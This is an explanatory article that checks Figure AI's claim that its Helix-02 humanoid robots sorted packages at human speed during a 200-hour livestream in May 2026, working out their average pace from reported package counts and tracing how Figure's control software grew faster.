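# How fast Figure's Helix-02 humanoid robots sorted packages compared with human workers

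## The livestream, the speed claim and the sorting task

Figure AI (Figure) is a company in San Jose, California, that builds humanoid robots. These have two arms, two legs and roughly human proportions, and can in principle work in spaces designed for people. Brett Adcock founded the company and is its chief executive. The current model, Figure 03 (F.03), is about 1.70 metres tall and weighs about 60 kilograms, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. Figure's neural network, Helix-02, runs on computers inside the robot and turns camera images and sensor readings into movements.

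In May 2026 Figure livestreamed several of these robots doing a single warehouse job for 200 hours. A robot picked up a small package, turned it so that the barcode faced down, put it on a conveyor belt and reached for the next one. Adcock said that people take about three seconds per package at this job and that his robots were approaching the same pace. Outsiders can measure very little from short edited videos of robots, but this public stream was continuous and had a package counter, so anyone can calculate the average time per package. A fair comparison with people also depends on what Adcock claimed and how much of a warehouse job the robots were doing.

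### From one shift to 200 hours

The stream began as a response to a dare. Scott Walter, who co-founded the simulation company Deneb Robotics in 1985, had argued publicly that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could work a full shift without human help. Adcock replied, "We already do this every day at Figure." Walter wanted proof, and Adcock wrote that he was texting the film crew and would livestream the next day, according to RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026). Glitchwire (2026) adds that Walter wanted the robots to match human speed as well as last eight hours. If that is right, speed was part of the test from the beginning.

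The livestream began on 13 May 2026. Some accounts, including Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026), say 14 May, but that is a day late. Alan Timm, a robot hobbyist, described the stream to a club mailing list on the morning of 13 May, California time, with a screenshot stamped 10:17. At about 9:30 on the morning of 15 May, Timm (2026) reported in *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)* that the run was approaching 48 hours. Together the two posts put the start between roughly 9:30 and 10:17 on 13 May, so the 200-hour mark would fall at around six in the evening on 21 May. That fits Notebookcheck's *Simply fascinating*, published on 21 May, which described a robot still on duty.

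Figure does not seem to have planned a 200-hour run. The robots reached the eight-hour target on the evening of 13 May, and Figure let them continue. Ticong (2026) reported in *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* that they had passed 17 hours on 14 May. Later that day Adcock announced that the run had passed 24 hours and explained, "After zero failures yesterday, we decided to keep going." There may have been an intermediate goal, which heise online gives as 20 hours and TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* gives as 24. The robots had worked for about 50 hours when Adcock gave Bloomberg Television an interview on Friday 15 May. They had passed 81 hours by 17 May, according to The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026). During the eight-day run, Figure also held a ten-hour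 contest between an intern and a robot, which the intern narrowly won.

heise online reports no failures over the full 200 hours, but it also reports robots dropping packages on the floor or placing them badly. So Adcock's "zero failures" means that no breakdown stopped the work. It doesn't count packages that land the wrong way up, or resets, in which a stuck robot returns by itself to a starting posture. Adcock told viewers to expect occasional resets.

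### What Adcock claimed about speed

Adcock's wording changed over the first three days, and the versions are not equivalent.

His post of 13 May invited people to watch a team of humanoids "running a full 8-hr shift at human performance levels", as The Machine Herald quotes it. The post didn't say whether performance meant speed, accuracy or stamina, and it gave no number for human performance, so the claim would have been hard to disprove. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI demonstrates Helix-02 humanoid robots on 8-hour shifts*, an early report on this version of the claim, noted the lack of detailed throughput figures and error rates.

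By the 24-hour mark, on 14 May, Adcock had said that people average about three seconds per package and that F.03 was approaching human parity. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run* relays both statements from the technology site Interesting Engineering. This version is far more specific than the first and also more modest, since it gives an average time for people and places the robots behind them by a margin Adcock did not specify.

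Other outlets reported the claim differently. TechRadar wrote that the robots were "now up to parity" with human speed, and Glitchwire described them as working at "comparable speed". These look like paraphrases of the same statement, but they disagree on whether the robots had caught up. "Approaching" is probably the better reading. The Asia Business Daily's *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?* also uses it, and a reporter is more likely to drop a hedge than to invent one.

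A day later, the claim was mostly unhedged. The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report of the 15 May interview, describes the robots as operating at "roughly human speed of about three seconds per package". On 14 May the three-second figure had applied only to people, so applying it to the robots as well amounts to a claim of approximate parity. "Roughly" and "about" leave a wide margin, because any pace between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds rounds to three, and a worker who takes 3.5 seconds per package needs 40 percent more time than one who takes 2.5.

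Figure's claim about stoppages weakened slightly during the run. At 30 hours, the company posted that the run had continued with "no downtime", according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. At about 50 hours, the claim in the Bloomberg report was "almost no downtime".

Adcock claimed less about accuracy. He described a 90 percent success rate at flipping packages for the barcode scanner as a goal, which suggests that the robots had not reached it. He didn't say how often people flip packages correctly, but an unmet accuracy target is hard to reconcile with "human performance levels" unless performance means only speed.

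Adcock gave no source for the three-second human benchmark in any of these reports, and it isn't clear whether it applies to a few minutes of brisk work or a whole shift with breaks.

### Average pace, working pace and throughput

That ambiguity matters because "seconds per package" can refer to two different quantities.

**Average pace** is elapsed time divided by packages counted, with all stops included. **Working pace** leaves the stops out and covers only the time when the worker or robot is actually handling packages. **Throughput** expresses the average pace as packages per hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

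throughput = 3,600 / average pace

At an average pace of 3 seconds per package, throughput is 1,200 packages an hour.

Suppose a robot spends exactly 3 seconds on each package but stands still for six minutes of every hour. It handles 1,080 packages in the other 54 minutes, so its working pace is 3 seconds per package and its average pace over the full hour is 3.33 seconds. Comparing one worker's working pace with another's average pace would be misleading, since in this case the mismatch alone would create a gap of about 11 percent. People take breaks too, so the mismatch could favor either side. Adcock's "about three seconds" could be a working pace or an average pace, for the robots or for the people.

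### The station

The robots worked at a single station. Incoming packages collected in a chute, and the robot turned to its left to grab one before putting it on the belt. The robot raises its left hand out of the way as it turns, and viewers who saw the hand go up towards the head suspected that a remote operator was adjusting a virtual-reality headset. Adcock told Bloomberg that the hand moves this way every time the robot turns for packages, and he denied that anyone was controlling the robot remotely. If someone had been, the robot's speed would partly have reflected the operator's. TechRadar wasn't persuaded by the headset theory, but Ticong pointed out that the whole demonstration came from Figure and had no independent audit.

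Only one robot worked at a time. Two others waited on chargers in the background, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. The robots' speed can therefore be compared with one person's, because total time divided by total packages gives the average time per package at a single workstation, however many robots take turns there.

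More than three robots took turns at the station. Viewers named the first ones Bob, Frank and Gary, and Figure added matching name tags. Timm noticed that a robot named Rose replaced Frank on 14 May, and The Rundown Robotics also lists a Jim. Frank was back by 21 May. The package total therefore combines the work of all the robots at the station and doesn't show how long any one of them could keep working.

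The reports that name a location place the station at Figure's headquarters, but they disagree about the city. The Machine Herald, citing Humanoids Daily, says Sunnyvale, and the Bloomberg report also calls Figure a Sunnyvale company. Notebookcheck and Humanoid Guide say San Jose. The headquarters was in San Jose in May 2026. The Real Deal's *Figure AI leases 99K sf for new headquarters plant in San Jose* (2025) describes the company's move from a 27,900-square-foot office in Sunnyvale to a 98,700-square-foot building on North First Street in San Jose. The funding announcement in Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* (2025) carries a San Jose dateline, and the campus in Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ* is also in San Jose and has an area for demonstrations. The Sunnyvale reports most likely repeat an old address.

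The robots were sorting packages in Figure's own building, not a customer's warehouse. Timm assumed that the conveyor returned the packages to the hopper. Jesse Coors-Blankenship, an investor, told Business Insider, according to Humanoid Guide, that the belt was one big circuit that kept bringing the same items back to the robot. He thought the exercise tested reliability and was not a realistic measure of throughput at a busy fulfilment centre.

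It is unclear how Coors-Blankenship knew that the packages were circulating in a loop, and Figure doesn't seem to have addressed the point. But he is very probably right, because the robots placed nearly 250,000 packages in eight days. Without a loop, Figure would have had to truck that many separate parcels on and off a technology campus for a demonstration that it had arranged overnight and kept extending.

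If the packages did recirculate, the counter recorded placements, not distinct parcels. The calculated pace would still hold, since turning over a box takes time whether or not it has been through before. But the test would have been less varied, because the robots would have kept handling the same boxes and bags, which Figure had chosen.

### How a robot handles one package

The robot first has to find the barcode. Its cameras can detect a barcode on a visible face while the package is still in the pile. Otherwise, the robot has to turn the package to look for it. Notebookcheck describes a robot rotating boxes between its fingers until the barcode appears, and sometimes needing a little more time.

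The robot then grasps the package, often with both hands. The Asia Business Daily, which gives the fullest account of these movements, also mentions robots reaching for boxes some distance away and reorienting others.

How far the robot turns a package depends on where the label starts. A package with its label on top needs half a turn, one with its label on the side needs a quarter turn, and one already label-down needs none, provided the robot can establish that the label is underneath. The robot then sets the package on the belt. With plastic-wrapped items, it sometimes also pressed down on the package so that a reader could scan the barcode properly.

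The label faces down because the barcode reader sits below the package and can scan only the face the package rests on. A barcode on the top or side goes unread, and someone or something downstream has to handle the package again. The Asia Business Daily refers to a reader at floor level, and Timm refers to a scanner at the end of the conveyor. It isn't certain that Figure's station had a working scanner; the layout may only have copied a line that would have one.

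How hard a package is to turn depends largely on its shape. A soft bag is nearly flat and will lie on one of two large faces, so it should need at most one flip, but loose plastic can crease across the barcode, which would explain the pressing. A padded envelope also has two large faces but is stiffer, so it should need less smoothing. Boxes are harder because they have six faces, and a box that is close to a cube can rest on any of them, though only one is correct.

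Viewers' observations fit this geometry. On the first day, Timm judged the robots almost perfect with soft packages but saw them put many boxes on the belt with the label facing sideways. Messerschmidt (2026) reported the same problem with cube-shaped boxes in *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, another copy of the same mailing-list discussion. These are casual impressions from people who had the stream on in the background, not a measured error rate.

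Package shape affects speed as well as accuracy. For a robot or a person, a run of flat bags with their labels already facing down should be faster to sort than a run of cubes with labels on the side. Figure has not disclosed the package mix in detail. Noqta describes the items as roughly uniform in size and mostly lightweight bags and cardboard, which seem to be among the easier items a parcel warehouse handles.

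### What the task leaves out

Sorting parcels normally means sending each one to the right destination, but the robots put every package onto the same belt with the same side down. In a real warehouse, the robots would feed packages to a scanner, and each destination would be chosen after the scanner read the barcode. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, made a similar point to Business Insider. According to Humanoid Guide's account of her remarks, the robot was doing one small part of package sorting, without the wider perception, manipulation and exception handling that a logistics centre requires.

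Exceptions are parcels and events that don't fit the routine. Noqta notes that the stream had no real provision for damaged or non-standard items, so the robots didn't have to set aside torn bags or redirect oversized cartons. Fox News also lists jammed belts, oddly placed labels and people walking through the work area. A person at a comparable station may have to stop and deal with any of these, which lowers their average pace.

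Marco Walther, another hobbyist in the thread with Messerschmidt, thought the task too narrow for a humanoid. He argued that the station looked permanent, so a company could fix pairs of arms on both sides of the belt, mount cameras overhead and get almost twice the output with no legs or batteries. Karim Virani replied that the stream was a repeatability test, and that a humanoid's real use is to walk to the next place in the line when the temporary worker there has called in sick. Both points seem right, but the livestream gave no evidence on Virani's scenario because the robots walked only between the station and the places where they charged or went for maintenance.

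The narrow task makes speed easier to measure, since each cycle ends in the same countable event. The fair human comparison is someone who only turns small packages label-down and puts them on a belt. An ordinary warehouse worker also spends time clearing jams and setting aside torn parcels, and would therefore look slower than the robots for reasons unrelated to how fast either can turn over a box.

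## What the package counts say about the robots' average pace

Over the whole run, the robots averaged slightly less than three seconds per package. The final count comes from a Korean newspaper article, the Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours*, which gives 249,560 packages in 200 hours. Two hundred hours is 720,000 seconds, so:

average pace = 720,000 / 249,560 = 2.89 seconds per package

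throughput = 249,560 / 200 = 1,248 packages per hour

At exactly three seconds per package, the robots would have placed 240,000 packages in that time. They placed 9,560 more, so they were about 4 percent faster than the pace Adcock gave for people. The package count measures only the robots' pace, and Adcock's figure of three seconds for people still has no source.

The robots were already averaging less than three seconds per package during the eight-hour shift that Figure originally planned. El Output's *Humanoid robots working live 24 hours a day on warehouse tasks* reports that they sorted more than 10,000 packages in the first eight hours. At three seconds each, they would have sorted 9,600.

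### Whether the 200 hours include the pauses

The 2.89-second average includes all stops only if the 200 hours were elapsed time. El Output describes an on-screen timer of accumulated operating time, which could in principle stop whenever the robots did. If it did, the calculation would leave out some of the pauses.

The timer seems to have run without stopping. Timm's screenshot shows the stream already under way at 10:17 a.m. California time on 13 May. In an email thread that Messerschmidt forwarded at 9:05 the next morning, nearly 23 hours later, Timm wrote that the robots were nearing 24 hours.

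Later reports also fit this timeline. Based on Timm's message, the stream should have reached 81 hours on the evening of 16 May in California, which was already 17 May in Seoul. The Machine Herald, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reported that the run had passed 81 hours by 17 May. The stream should have reached 110 hours around midnight at the end of 17 May, and The Rundown Robotics' 18 May newsletter, *Figure’s humanoid bingewatch is still ongoing*, reported that the robots had passed 110 hours.

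The Asia Business Daily's end date of 22 May also matches, because the 200-hour mark should have fallen at about 6 p.m. on 21 May in California, which was 10 a.m. on 22 May in Korea. The newspaper's start date of 14 May is also the Korean date, because the stream began at about 2 a.m. there.

Checking the dates could miss a few uncounted hours. But each uncounted hour would add only 0.014 seconds to the average, and it would take about eight of them to slow the robots to three seconds per package. So the 2.89-second average very probably already includes the pauses, along with any time lost when a robot got stuck or another took its place. The robots must have been somewhat faster than that while working, and subtracting the pauses again when comparing them with people would count the pauses twice.

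### The counts reported along the way

Most of the earlier counts are round numbers, and several come second-hand. Figure gave the 30-hour count in a post on X. Two of Adcock's updates appear in short items on a trading website, Traders Union's *Brett Adcock notes humanoid robots have sorted over 28000 packages continuously* and *Brett Adcock*. The 72-hour count appears in OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours*. The Machine Herald credits the two exact counts before the end to Humanoids Daily (33,137) and the Seoul Economic Daily (101,391).

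The paces below take each pair of numbers at face value, so "more than 17 hours" becomes 17 hours and "over 22,000" becomes 22,000.

| Elapsed time | Packages counted | Average pace (seconds per package) | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | more than 10,000 | 2.88 | El Output |
| more than 17 hours | over 22,000 | 2.78 | Ticong |
| about 22 hours | more than 28,000 | 2.83 | Adcock, via Traders Union |
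| about 26 hours | 33,137 | 2.82 | Humanoids Daily, via The Machine Herald |
| 30 hours | more than 38,000 | 2.84 | Figure, via TechRepublic |
| more than 40 hours | over 50,000 | 2.88 | TechRepublic |
| over 50 hours | more than 63,000 | 2.86 | Adcock, via Traders Union |
| about 72 hours | 88,000 | 2.95 | OODA Loop |
| 81 hours | 101,391 | 2.88 | Seoul Economic Daily, via The Machine Herald |
| past 110 hours | over 140,000 | 2.83 | The Rundown Robotics |
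| 200 hours | 249,560 | 2.89 | Asia Business Daily |

Every row is below three seconds. The differences between the rows mean little, because rounding alone can produce them.

The average pace implied by the count of "more than 28,000" packages depends on how long the robots had been running. TechRepublic gives that count for the 24-hour mark, which works out to 3.09 seconds per package, slower than Adcock's figure for people. But according to Traders Union, Adcock posted the count when the robots still had two hours to go. At 22 hours, the average is 2.83 seconds, which is faster than his figure for people.

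The next exact count shows that the earlier time is right. If the counter had stood at 28,000 after 24 hours and 33,137 after 26, the robots would have placed 5,137 packages in two hours, or one every 1.4 seconds, a pace they never came close to over any longer period. Over four hours, the same number works out to one every 2.8 seconds, in line with the rest of the run. According to Humanoid Guide's summary of Business Insider, Adcock also reported more than 30,000 packages by Thursday morning, 14 May, when the robots were only just reaching 24 hours.

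The figures from around 50 hours also differ. Adcock told Bloomberg that the robots were approaching 60,000 packages, and 60,000 in 50 hours is 3.00 seconds each. His post for "over 50 hours" gave more than 63,000, or 2.86 seconds each. At the run's average pace, the counter would have passed 60,000 after about 48 hours, so the number he gave Bloomberg was probably slightly old.

Outdated counts might explain why Adcock said on 14 May that the robots were approaching human parity, when by the counter they were already averaging under three seconds per package. Dividing 24 hours by 28,000 packages gives 3.09 seconds, which would have looked close to parity. This is a guess, and he may have been cautious or had accuracy in mind as well as speed.

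Rounding affects the estimate most early in the run. "More than 17 hours" could be anything up to 18, and "over 22,000" packages could be anything up to 22,999, so the average pace to that point could have been anywhere from 2.66 to 2.95 seconds per package. At 200 hours the count is exact, and a half-hour error in the time would leave the average between 2.88 and 2.89 seconds.

Uncertainty about when the counter was read also makes the counts unreliable for measuring pace over short stretches. From 72 to 81 hours, the reported counts imply 2.42 seconds per package, much faster than the robots managed over any long period. El Output reported a count above 17,000 at about 13 hours and approaching 18,000 at about 14 hours, which implies at least 3.6 seconds per package. Both the fast and slow stretches could simply result from someone reading the counter an hour or two before or after the stated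 time.

Some coverage of the 200-hour run gives a total of 149,000 packages, about 100,000 too few. The Rundown Robotics had already reported more than 140,000 by 18 May. For 149,000 to be the final total, the robots would have had to place fewer than 9,000 packages in the last 90 hours, or one every 36 seconds at best. The figure could be a mid-run count, since at the average pace the robots would have passed 149,000 after about 119 hours, on the morning of 18 May. It could also be a typo for 249,000.

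### Whether the robots slowed down

The three exact counts are the best evidence on this, because only the times attached to them are uncertain. They divide the run into three stretches:

| Stretch of the run | Length | Packages placed | Average pace (seconds per package) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to 26 hours | 26 hours | 33,137 | 2.82 |
| 26 to 81 hours | 55 hours | 68,254 | 2.90 |
| 81 to 200 hours | 119 hours | 148,169 | 2.89 |

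The robots kept essentially the same pace from the second day to the end. If each reported time could be off by half an hour either way, they averaged between 2.85 and 2.95 seconds per package in the middle stretch and between 2.87 and 2.92 in the last. Those ranges rule out a slowdown of more than about 2.5 percent.

The robots appear to have been about 0.08 seconds per package faster in the first 26 hours than from then to the 81-hour mark, but the difference is too small to be good evidence of wear. If Humanoids Daily took its reading at 26 hours and 30 minutes and reported "about 26 hours", the robots would have averaged 2.88 seconds per package up to that reading and 2.87 afterwards.

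However, a robot could have worked slowly for an hour on the sixth day without noticeably changing an average taken over 119 hours.

### What the counter counts

All of these results depend on the count Figure showed during the broadcast, which, according to El Output, was the total for all the robots together. The same article says a single robot sorted more than 17,000 packages in about 13 hours, but that must be a misreading of the combined total, because the robots were already taking turns on the first day.

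Figure doesn't seem to have explained what triggers the counter. It could be a barcode scanner under the belt, a sensor that detects anything passing along the belt, or the robot's own software registering each completed placement.

The meaning of the 2.89-second average depends on what triggers the counter. If successful barcode scans trigger it, the count leaves out packages that landed with the label on the side or on top. The robots would then have handled more than 249,560 packages, at an average of less than 2.89 seconds each. With either of the other two triggers, the count would include packages placed the wrong way up, so 2.89 seconds would be the time per package handled, and the time per correctly placed package would be longer. The Machine Herald notes that Figure has not disclosed the rate of misplaced packages, so one time can't be calculated from the other.

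The only outside observation of the counter's accuracy comes from Timm. On the first morning, he wrote in the thread that Messerschmidt forwarded that "if anything the package counter is undercounting". The stream had then been running for an hour or two at most. Later that day he reported seeing many boxes with the label facing sideways. These would explain an undercount if the counter ignored packages that a scanner couldn't read, but Timm didn't suggest this or say how many packages the counter had missed.

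If the counter missed one placement in twenty, the true total would be about 262,700 and the average pace 2.74 seconds, faster than the recorded count implies. The count would have to be about 4 percent too high for the true pace to be three seconds.

Anyone with a recording of the stream could check this by counting placements for ten minutes and comparing the total with the rise in the on-screen counter, which should be about 208 at the average pace. Noting which packages the counter skips, if any, would also show whether it includes wrongly placed ones.

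## How Figure's control system became faster at handling packages

In early 2025, about fifteen months before the livestream, Figure 02 robots took about 5.0 seconds to handle a package. By June 2025 they took 4.05 seconds, according to Figure's *Scaling Helix*. The next model, Figure 03, averaged 2.89 seconds on the livestream.

| Date | Robot | Seconds per package | Packages per hour | Label-down rate |
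|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Figure 02 | about 5.0 | 720 | about 70% |
| June 2025 | Figure 02 | 4.05 | 889 | above 92% |
| May 2026 | Figure 03 | 2.89 | 1,248 | not published |

The robot's throughput rose by about 23 percent in the roughly three months before the June announcement, which the newsletter Superintelligence dates to 7 June 2025. It rose by another 40 percent over the next eleven months.

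The 2025 times may not be fully comparable with the livestream average. Figure measured them in controlled tests and didn't say how long the tests lasted or whether the times included resets. If the times excluded resets, the robots have improved by more than the table shows. But the task may also have become easier. In early 2025 Figure described robots moving packages from one conveyor belt to another, so the robots had to grasp moving items. On the livestream, packages collected in a chute, where they were probably easier to pick up.

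### How the robots learned the task

The original control system, Helix, had two parts. According to Figure's *Helix*, System 2 interpreted the scene and any spoken command, then passed a goal to System 1, a policy (a trained network) that turned the goal, camera images and sensor readings into movements 200 times a second. The Decoder reported that System 2 had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and System 1 had 80 million. The published speed gains of 2025 came from changes to System 1 and its training.

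The policy learned by imitation. People controlled the robots remotely (teleoperation) while Figure recorded the camera images and the robots' movements. Training then adjusted the network until it produced similar movements in similar situations.

Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, published a week after the company introduced Helix, describes several improvements for package handling. One was stereo vision, which the earlier policy lacked. The new policy merged the images from two cameras early in the network, so it could judge distance from the differences between them, much as people do with two eyes. Merging the images early also avoided extra computation by keeping the amount of data in later stages constant.

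Throughput was 60 percent higher with stereo vision than without it. A robot that misjudges distance closes its hand in the wrong place and has to try again, so better depth perception can save a lot of time even if the arms move no faster. The stereo version could also handle flat envelopes, although its training data contained none.

Figure also began discarding demonstrations in which the operator was slow, missed the package or failed. It kept those in which something unpredictable went wrong and the operator corrected it, so that the robot could learn to recover too. Staff worked with the operators to make their techniques more uniform. A policy trained on the curated demonstrations had 40 percent higher throughput than one trained on the uncurated set, with a third less data. Eight hours of good demonstrations were enough to produce a capable policy.

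This is to be expected from imitation. If the demonstrations contain hesitation and several ways of turning the same box, the policy can learn the hesitation and mix up the techniques.

Figure also made it possible to run one policy on several robots. Robots differ slightly in camera alignment and joint response, so the same command can put their hands in slightly different places. Figure trained a network to estimate the position of a robot's hands from its own cameras, and the robot used those estimates to calibrate itself. Figure then moved a policy trained on one robot's data to several others and reported comparable performance. This would be useful at a station where robots take turns, as on the livestream, though Figure doesn't seem to have said whether Helix-02 calibrates itself this way.

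### Sport Mode

A policy that imitates people would normally move at about their speed. Figure found a simple way around this, which it called Sport Mode.

System 1 outputs a short run of future movements at once, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the chunk at a fixed rate of 200 movements a second, so a chunk of 200 movements lasts one second.

Sport Mode shortens the chunk before the robot carries it out. In Figure's example, the new chunk is 0.8 times as long as the original. For a one-second chunk, the calculation is:

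200 movements × 0.8 = 160 movements

160 movements / 200 movements per second = 0.8 seconds

The software spaces 160 new points evenly from the beginning of the motion to the end and calculates each one from the original points on either side of it. The robot's hand follows nearly the same path in fewer, larger steps. The method requires no new training. Deleting the last 40 movements instead would leave the hand short of its target.

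Figure described the example as a 20 percent speed-up because the motion takes 20 percent less time. This means the robot's hand moves 25 percent faster (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). If a 5-second package cycle consisted entirely of such motion, it would take 4 seconds in Sport Mode.

Figure found that the method worked well up to a speed-up of 50 percent. It isn't clear whether this means 1.5 times as fast or half the time, which would be twice as fast. Either way, at that setting the robot handled packages faster than the people who had demonstrated the task by remote control, even counting the time spent on resets.

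Beyond a 50 percent speedup, throughput fell substantially. The motions became too imprecise, and the robot needed frequent resets. Basic mechanics helps explain why. Playing a motion at 1.5 times the speed requires 2.25 times the acceleration, and doubling the speed requires four times the acceleration. The motors have to work much harder to keep the hand on its path, and a loosely held package is more likely to slip. A package that the robot flips or drops also takes as long to fall as before, even though the hands move on sooner.

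A few extra resets can outweigh the time saved by faster movement. If faster movement saved 0.8 seconds per package and a reset took 20 seconds, one additional reset every 25 packages would cancel the gain.

### More demonstrations made the robots faster and more accurate

For the June 2025 results, Figure tested how much the amount of training data mattered. It trained the same network on about 10, 20, 40 and 60 hours of demonstrations and kept the other settings the same.

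When the data increased from 10 to 60 hours, the robot's time per package fell from 6.84 to 4.31 seconds, raising its throughput from about 526 to 835 packages an hour. The share of packages it placed label-down rose from 88.2 to 94.4 percent.

The robot became faster and more accurate at the same time. Failed grasps and unnecessary turns can take up much of the time in this task, so a policy that finds the label sooner and grips the package properly the first time will improve both speed and accuracy.

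The 10-hour result is considerably slower than the 5.0 seconds Figure achieved in early 2025, when it reported that eight hours of curated data were enough. The packages may explain the difference, since the 5.0-second result was for a simplified set, while the June tests added soft plastic bags, padded envelopes and other thin or flexible parcels. Sport Mode could also explain some of it, because Figure didn't say whether it was on in either measurement. If the packages were the main reason, the choice of packages can change the handling time by more than a second, as much as the whole gain between June 2025 and the livestream.

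Performance was still rising steadily at 60 hours of data, so Figure concluded that the policy would probably keep improving with more. That seems reasonable, though the experiment can't show where the improvement would level off.

### How memory and touch removed long pauses

Figure also ran an ablation study, which compares versions of a system with different parts switched off. Figure trained every version on the same 60 hours of demonstrations, so differences in data couldn't explain the results.

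The simplest version had a single camera view and no memory. It often grasped packages in the wrong place and stood idle for long periods. Stereo vision improved the grasps and raised throughput, but the long pauses continued.

The pauses happened because the policy couldn't track elapsed time. An operator might briefly hold a package still before turning it. A policy that sees only the current moment can learn to do the same, but it can't tell whether it has been holding still for a tenth of a second or for five seconds. If nothing in view changes, it may keep holding still.

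Longer action chunks could help the robot through such a moment, because a chunk might already include the next turn. However, the robot would then make new decisions less often and react more slowly if the package slipped. Figure instead gave the policy information about the recent past.

**Vision memory** combines information from recent camera frames. It lets the robot keep track of which sides of a package it has already checked, or return to an angle where the label was partly visible. Without it, the robot might turn a bag over and then needlessly turn it over again. Vision memory cut handling time by about half a second.

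**State history** gives the policy a record of the recent positions of the hands, torso and head. The policy can then choose new actions more often while keeping them consistent with the movement already under way. If a grasp goes slightly wrong, the robot can correct it partway through.

**Force feedback** gives the policy a measure of how hard the robot is pressing on things. For instance, the robot can stop lowering a package when it touches the belt, adjust its grip on a rigid box, and avoid pushing so hard that it loses its balance.

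After Figure added state history and force feedback, the robot no longer stalled, and the label-down rate reached about 94 percent. Figure describes the effect of the two additions together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The explanation about elapsed time suggests that state history did more to end the stalling, and force feedback probably did more to improve grip and placement.

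The robots also learned from the demonstrations to flick soft bags to turn them over, pat down wrinkled plastic, and push one package away while reaching for the next. Overlapping those last two movements saves time because the next cycle begins before the last one has finished.

### The fastest 2025 model was slightly less accurate

Figure later increased the number of parameters in the network's decoder by 50 percent, which cut average handling time from 4.31 to 4.05 seconds. Figure described the larger model's accuracy only as "above 92%". The 94.4 percent rate is for the 4.31-second model.

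Figure's opening summary lists 4.05 seconds alongside a success rate of about 95 percent, so a reader could mistakenly assume that one model achieved both.

The faster model was probably still the better one overall. Taking its accuracy as exactly 92 percent gives these hourly figures:

| Model | Packages per hour | Label-down | Wrongly placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.31 seconds, 94.4% | 835 | 788 | 47 |
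| 4.05 seconds, 92% | 889 | 818 | 71 |

The larger model would place about 30 more packages correctly every hour, but also about 24 more incorrectly. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much it costs to deal with a package the scanner can't read.

### Helix-02 controls the whole body

The robots on the livestream ran Helix-02, a later version. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, dates its first demonstration to 27 January 2026. In that demonstration, a robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions.

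The original Helix controlled only the upper body. Helix-02 also controls the legs, and it has three layers, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

System 2 is still the slowest layer. It interprets the scene and instructions such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" and produces a sequence of goals, encoded as numbers, for the next layer.

System 1 turns those goals and the sensor readings into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. It now receives images from cameras in the palms as well as the head, and it also uses fingertip sensors that can detect a force equal to the weight of about three grams. The palm cameras and fingertip sensors are new in Figure 03. A palm camera can see an object when the robot's hand blocks the view from the head, which could help the robot find a label on the underside of a package.

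System 0, the new layer, keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second, so it can make five adjustments for every target from System 1. In the average package time of 2.89 seconds, System 1 would set about 578 targets and System 0 would send about 2,890 commands.

System 0 is a small network with 10 million parameters. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, converted to fit the robot's joints. The training took place entirely in simulation and used reinforcement learning, in which the network tried many actions and received rewards for reproducing the human motions without losing its balance. Figure ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and varied their physical properties so that System 0 would also work on real robots, which differ slightly from one another. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written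 code.

Whole-body control matters at a package station because reaching changes a robot's balance. In *I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages*, James Pain (2026) writes that he saw the robot on the livestream lean forward to grab packages slightly too far away. A robot that can lean while its arms keep working doesn't need to stop, step closer and steady itself first. Older control systems often handled those steps separately, which Figure says made them slow.

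Two reports on Helix 2.5, the successor that Figure introduced in September 2026, also describe how Helix-02 was trained. Its training began from an existing vision-language model, a network that had already learned to connect images with text, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*). Helix-02 also relied on data from the places where it would work, according to a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, 2026). If Figure trained the package policy the same way, the robots had probably practised at the livestream station or one very like it. They might then be slower in an unfamiliar warehouse, at least until Figure collected data there.

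### What explains the latest gain in speed

Figure published experiments that explain much of the improvement up to June 2025. It doesn't seem to have published anything similar for the improvement from 4.05 to 2.89 seconds. Its January post on Helix-02 has no package-sorting results. A March follow-up, *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, is about housework, and Adcock (2026) announced Helix 2.5 as a test of whether robots could work in unfamiliar homes.

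Figure has described the new sensors, whole-body control and the general design of Helix-02, but not how they affect package-handling speed. It also hasn't disclosed how many hours of package demonstrations it used for the livestream policy, or how fast that policy would run on the older Figure 02.

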